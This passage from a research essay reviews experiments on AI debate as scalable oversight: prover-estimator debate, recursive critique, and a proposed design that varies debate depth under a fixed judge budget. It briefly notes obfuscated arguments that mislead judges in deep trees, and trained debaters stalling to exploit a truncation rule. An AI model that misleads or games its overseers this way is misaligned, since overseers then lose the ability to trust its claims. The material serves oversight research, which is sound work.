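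Since then, researchers have moved from hidden passages towards problems that the judge can read in full, and from assigned sides towards debaters who choose their own answers. They have also begun to train the debaters. An early example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. The older null results came from weaker models and judges who could not read the text, so they are poor evidence about whether extra rounds would help today.

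### The one test with recursion

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover offers subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. Their experiment used recursion but did not compare depths.

Each debate started from a claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question from QuALITY was correct. Two copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters played the prover and the estimator. Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion. At the end, a stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the last claim several times and took the majority verdict.

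Training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory even if ordinary training never produces the honest strategy.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version shows more basic problems. The first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the subclaim below it had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

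The sample reaches its last claim after two levels. Guan and Hou restricted the depth and the number of subclaims to save tokens and time, but they do not report the maximum for either. They list the shallow trees as a limitation because obfuscated arguments become dangerous in deep trees with many dependent steps.

But the failure probably happened mainly because the prover could not reliably split a claim even once, not because of depth. More levels would have given it more chances to go off topic. If each split had a 70% chance of producing a subclaim relevant to the claim above it, only 49% of debates would still be on topic after two levels and 17% after five. The final check also determines the labels for the claims above it, so an irrelevant last claim can give both models misleading training labels.

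The models were also very small by current standards, and training the largest for 120 steps took four days. Guan and Hou planned to compare the protocol with a single model answering directly and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report no results for either. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the probabilities, the recursion or the weakness of the models caused the problems. They suggest making sure that the final checks are reliable and the splits make sense before training both sides and testing deep trees with hidden flaws.

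### Experiments that come close to varying depth

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method that has something in common with recursion. Two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing for fixed sides. Compared with ordinary debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The result fits the idea that narrowing a dispute helps most when the judge is weak, but the difference could also have come from the models cooperating.

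*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) uses several levels of critique, starting with a critique of an answer, then a critique of that critique, and so on. Higher levels seem to move the judge's attention from specific details towards more abstract principles, while a recursive debate moves towards smaller and more specific claims. The paper leaves the best number of levels to future research.

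### The missing experiment

To test a depth limit, researchers would have to change the depth while keeping the questions and the judge budget the same. Otherwise a deeper debate might do better simply because the judge reads more.

The 2019 OpenAI rules make such a comparison fairly easy to design. Each round contains at most 1,000 characters, so a budget of 8,000 characters pays for eight rounds. These could be divided in four ways:

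| Depth | Claims discussed | Rounds per claim | Characters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 1 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1 level | 2 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 3 levels | 4 | 2 | 8,000 |
| 7 levels | 8 | 1 | 8,000 |

Existing experiments on the number of turns test only different versions of the first row. They can show whether a judge benefits from hearing more about the same answer, but not whether the judge would do better with the same amount of text about a smaller claim.

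Some questions should have trees that fit within the limit and others should have trees that don't, because a truncation rule only matters in the second case. Programs with a planted error would work well, since the researchers would know which subclaims are false. The experiment should also include equal numbers of true and false answers, because a rule under which unresolved claims lose would look excellent if every answer were false.

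For each depth, the researchers could then compare three truncation rules: letting the judge guess, falling back on the judge's prior belief, and rejecting anything unresolved. If the debaters are untrained and don't know the rule, one set of transcripts is enough to test all three. Trained debaters will adapt to the rule, for instance by stalling if an unresolved claim wins, so each combination of depth and rule needs its own training run. Four depths and three rules would take 12 runs.

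To explain the results, researchers would need to record overall accuracy as well as how often the critic chose a false subclaim at each level, how often the debate ran out of levels, and how often the judge was wrong about the last claim. A designer needs these last three rates to estimate the best depth for a new set of questions.

The experiment would need many more questions than Arcadia Alignment's 28. Reliably distinguishing 80% from 85% accuracy would take about 900 debates per condition, or 3,600 for the four depths. At ten minutes each, that is 600 hours of judging. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take only about 200 debates per condition, or 133 hours in total.

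Language-model judges would be much cheaper than human judges, but their results may not apply to people. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns per debater. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

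A fair test should also compare extra depth with extra judges, since both use the same budget. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of groups of people who cast weighted votes after reading a debate rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Judges should probably vote without discussing the debate first. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied discussion among language-model judges. With six judges, the share of unanimous panels rose from 55% before discussion to 95% after one round and 99% after three. Accuracy barely changed, so the wrong verdicts became unanimous too.
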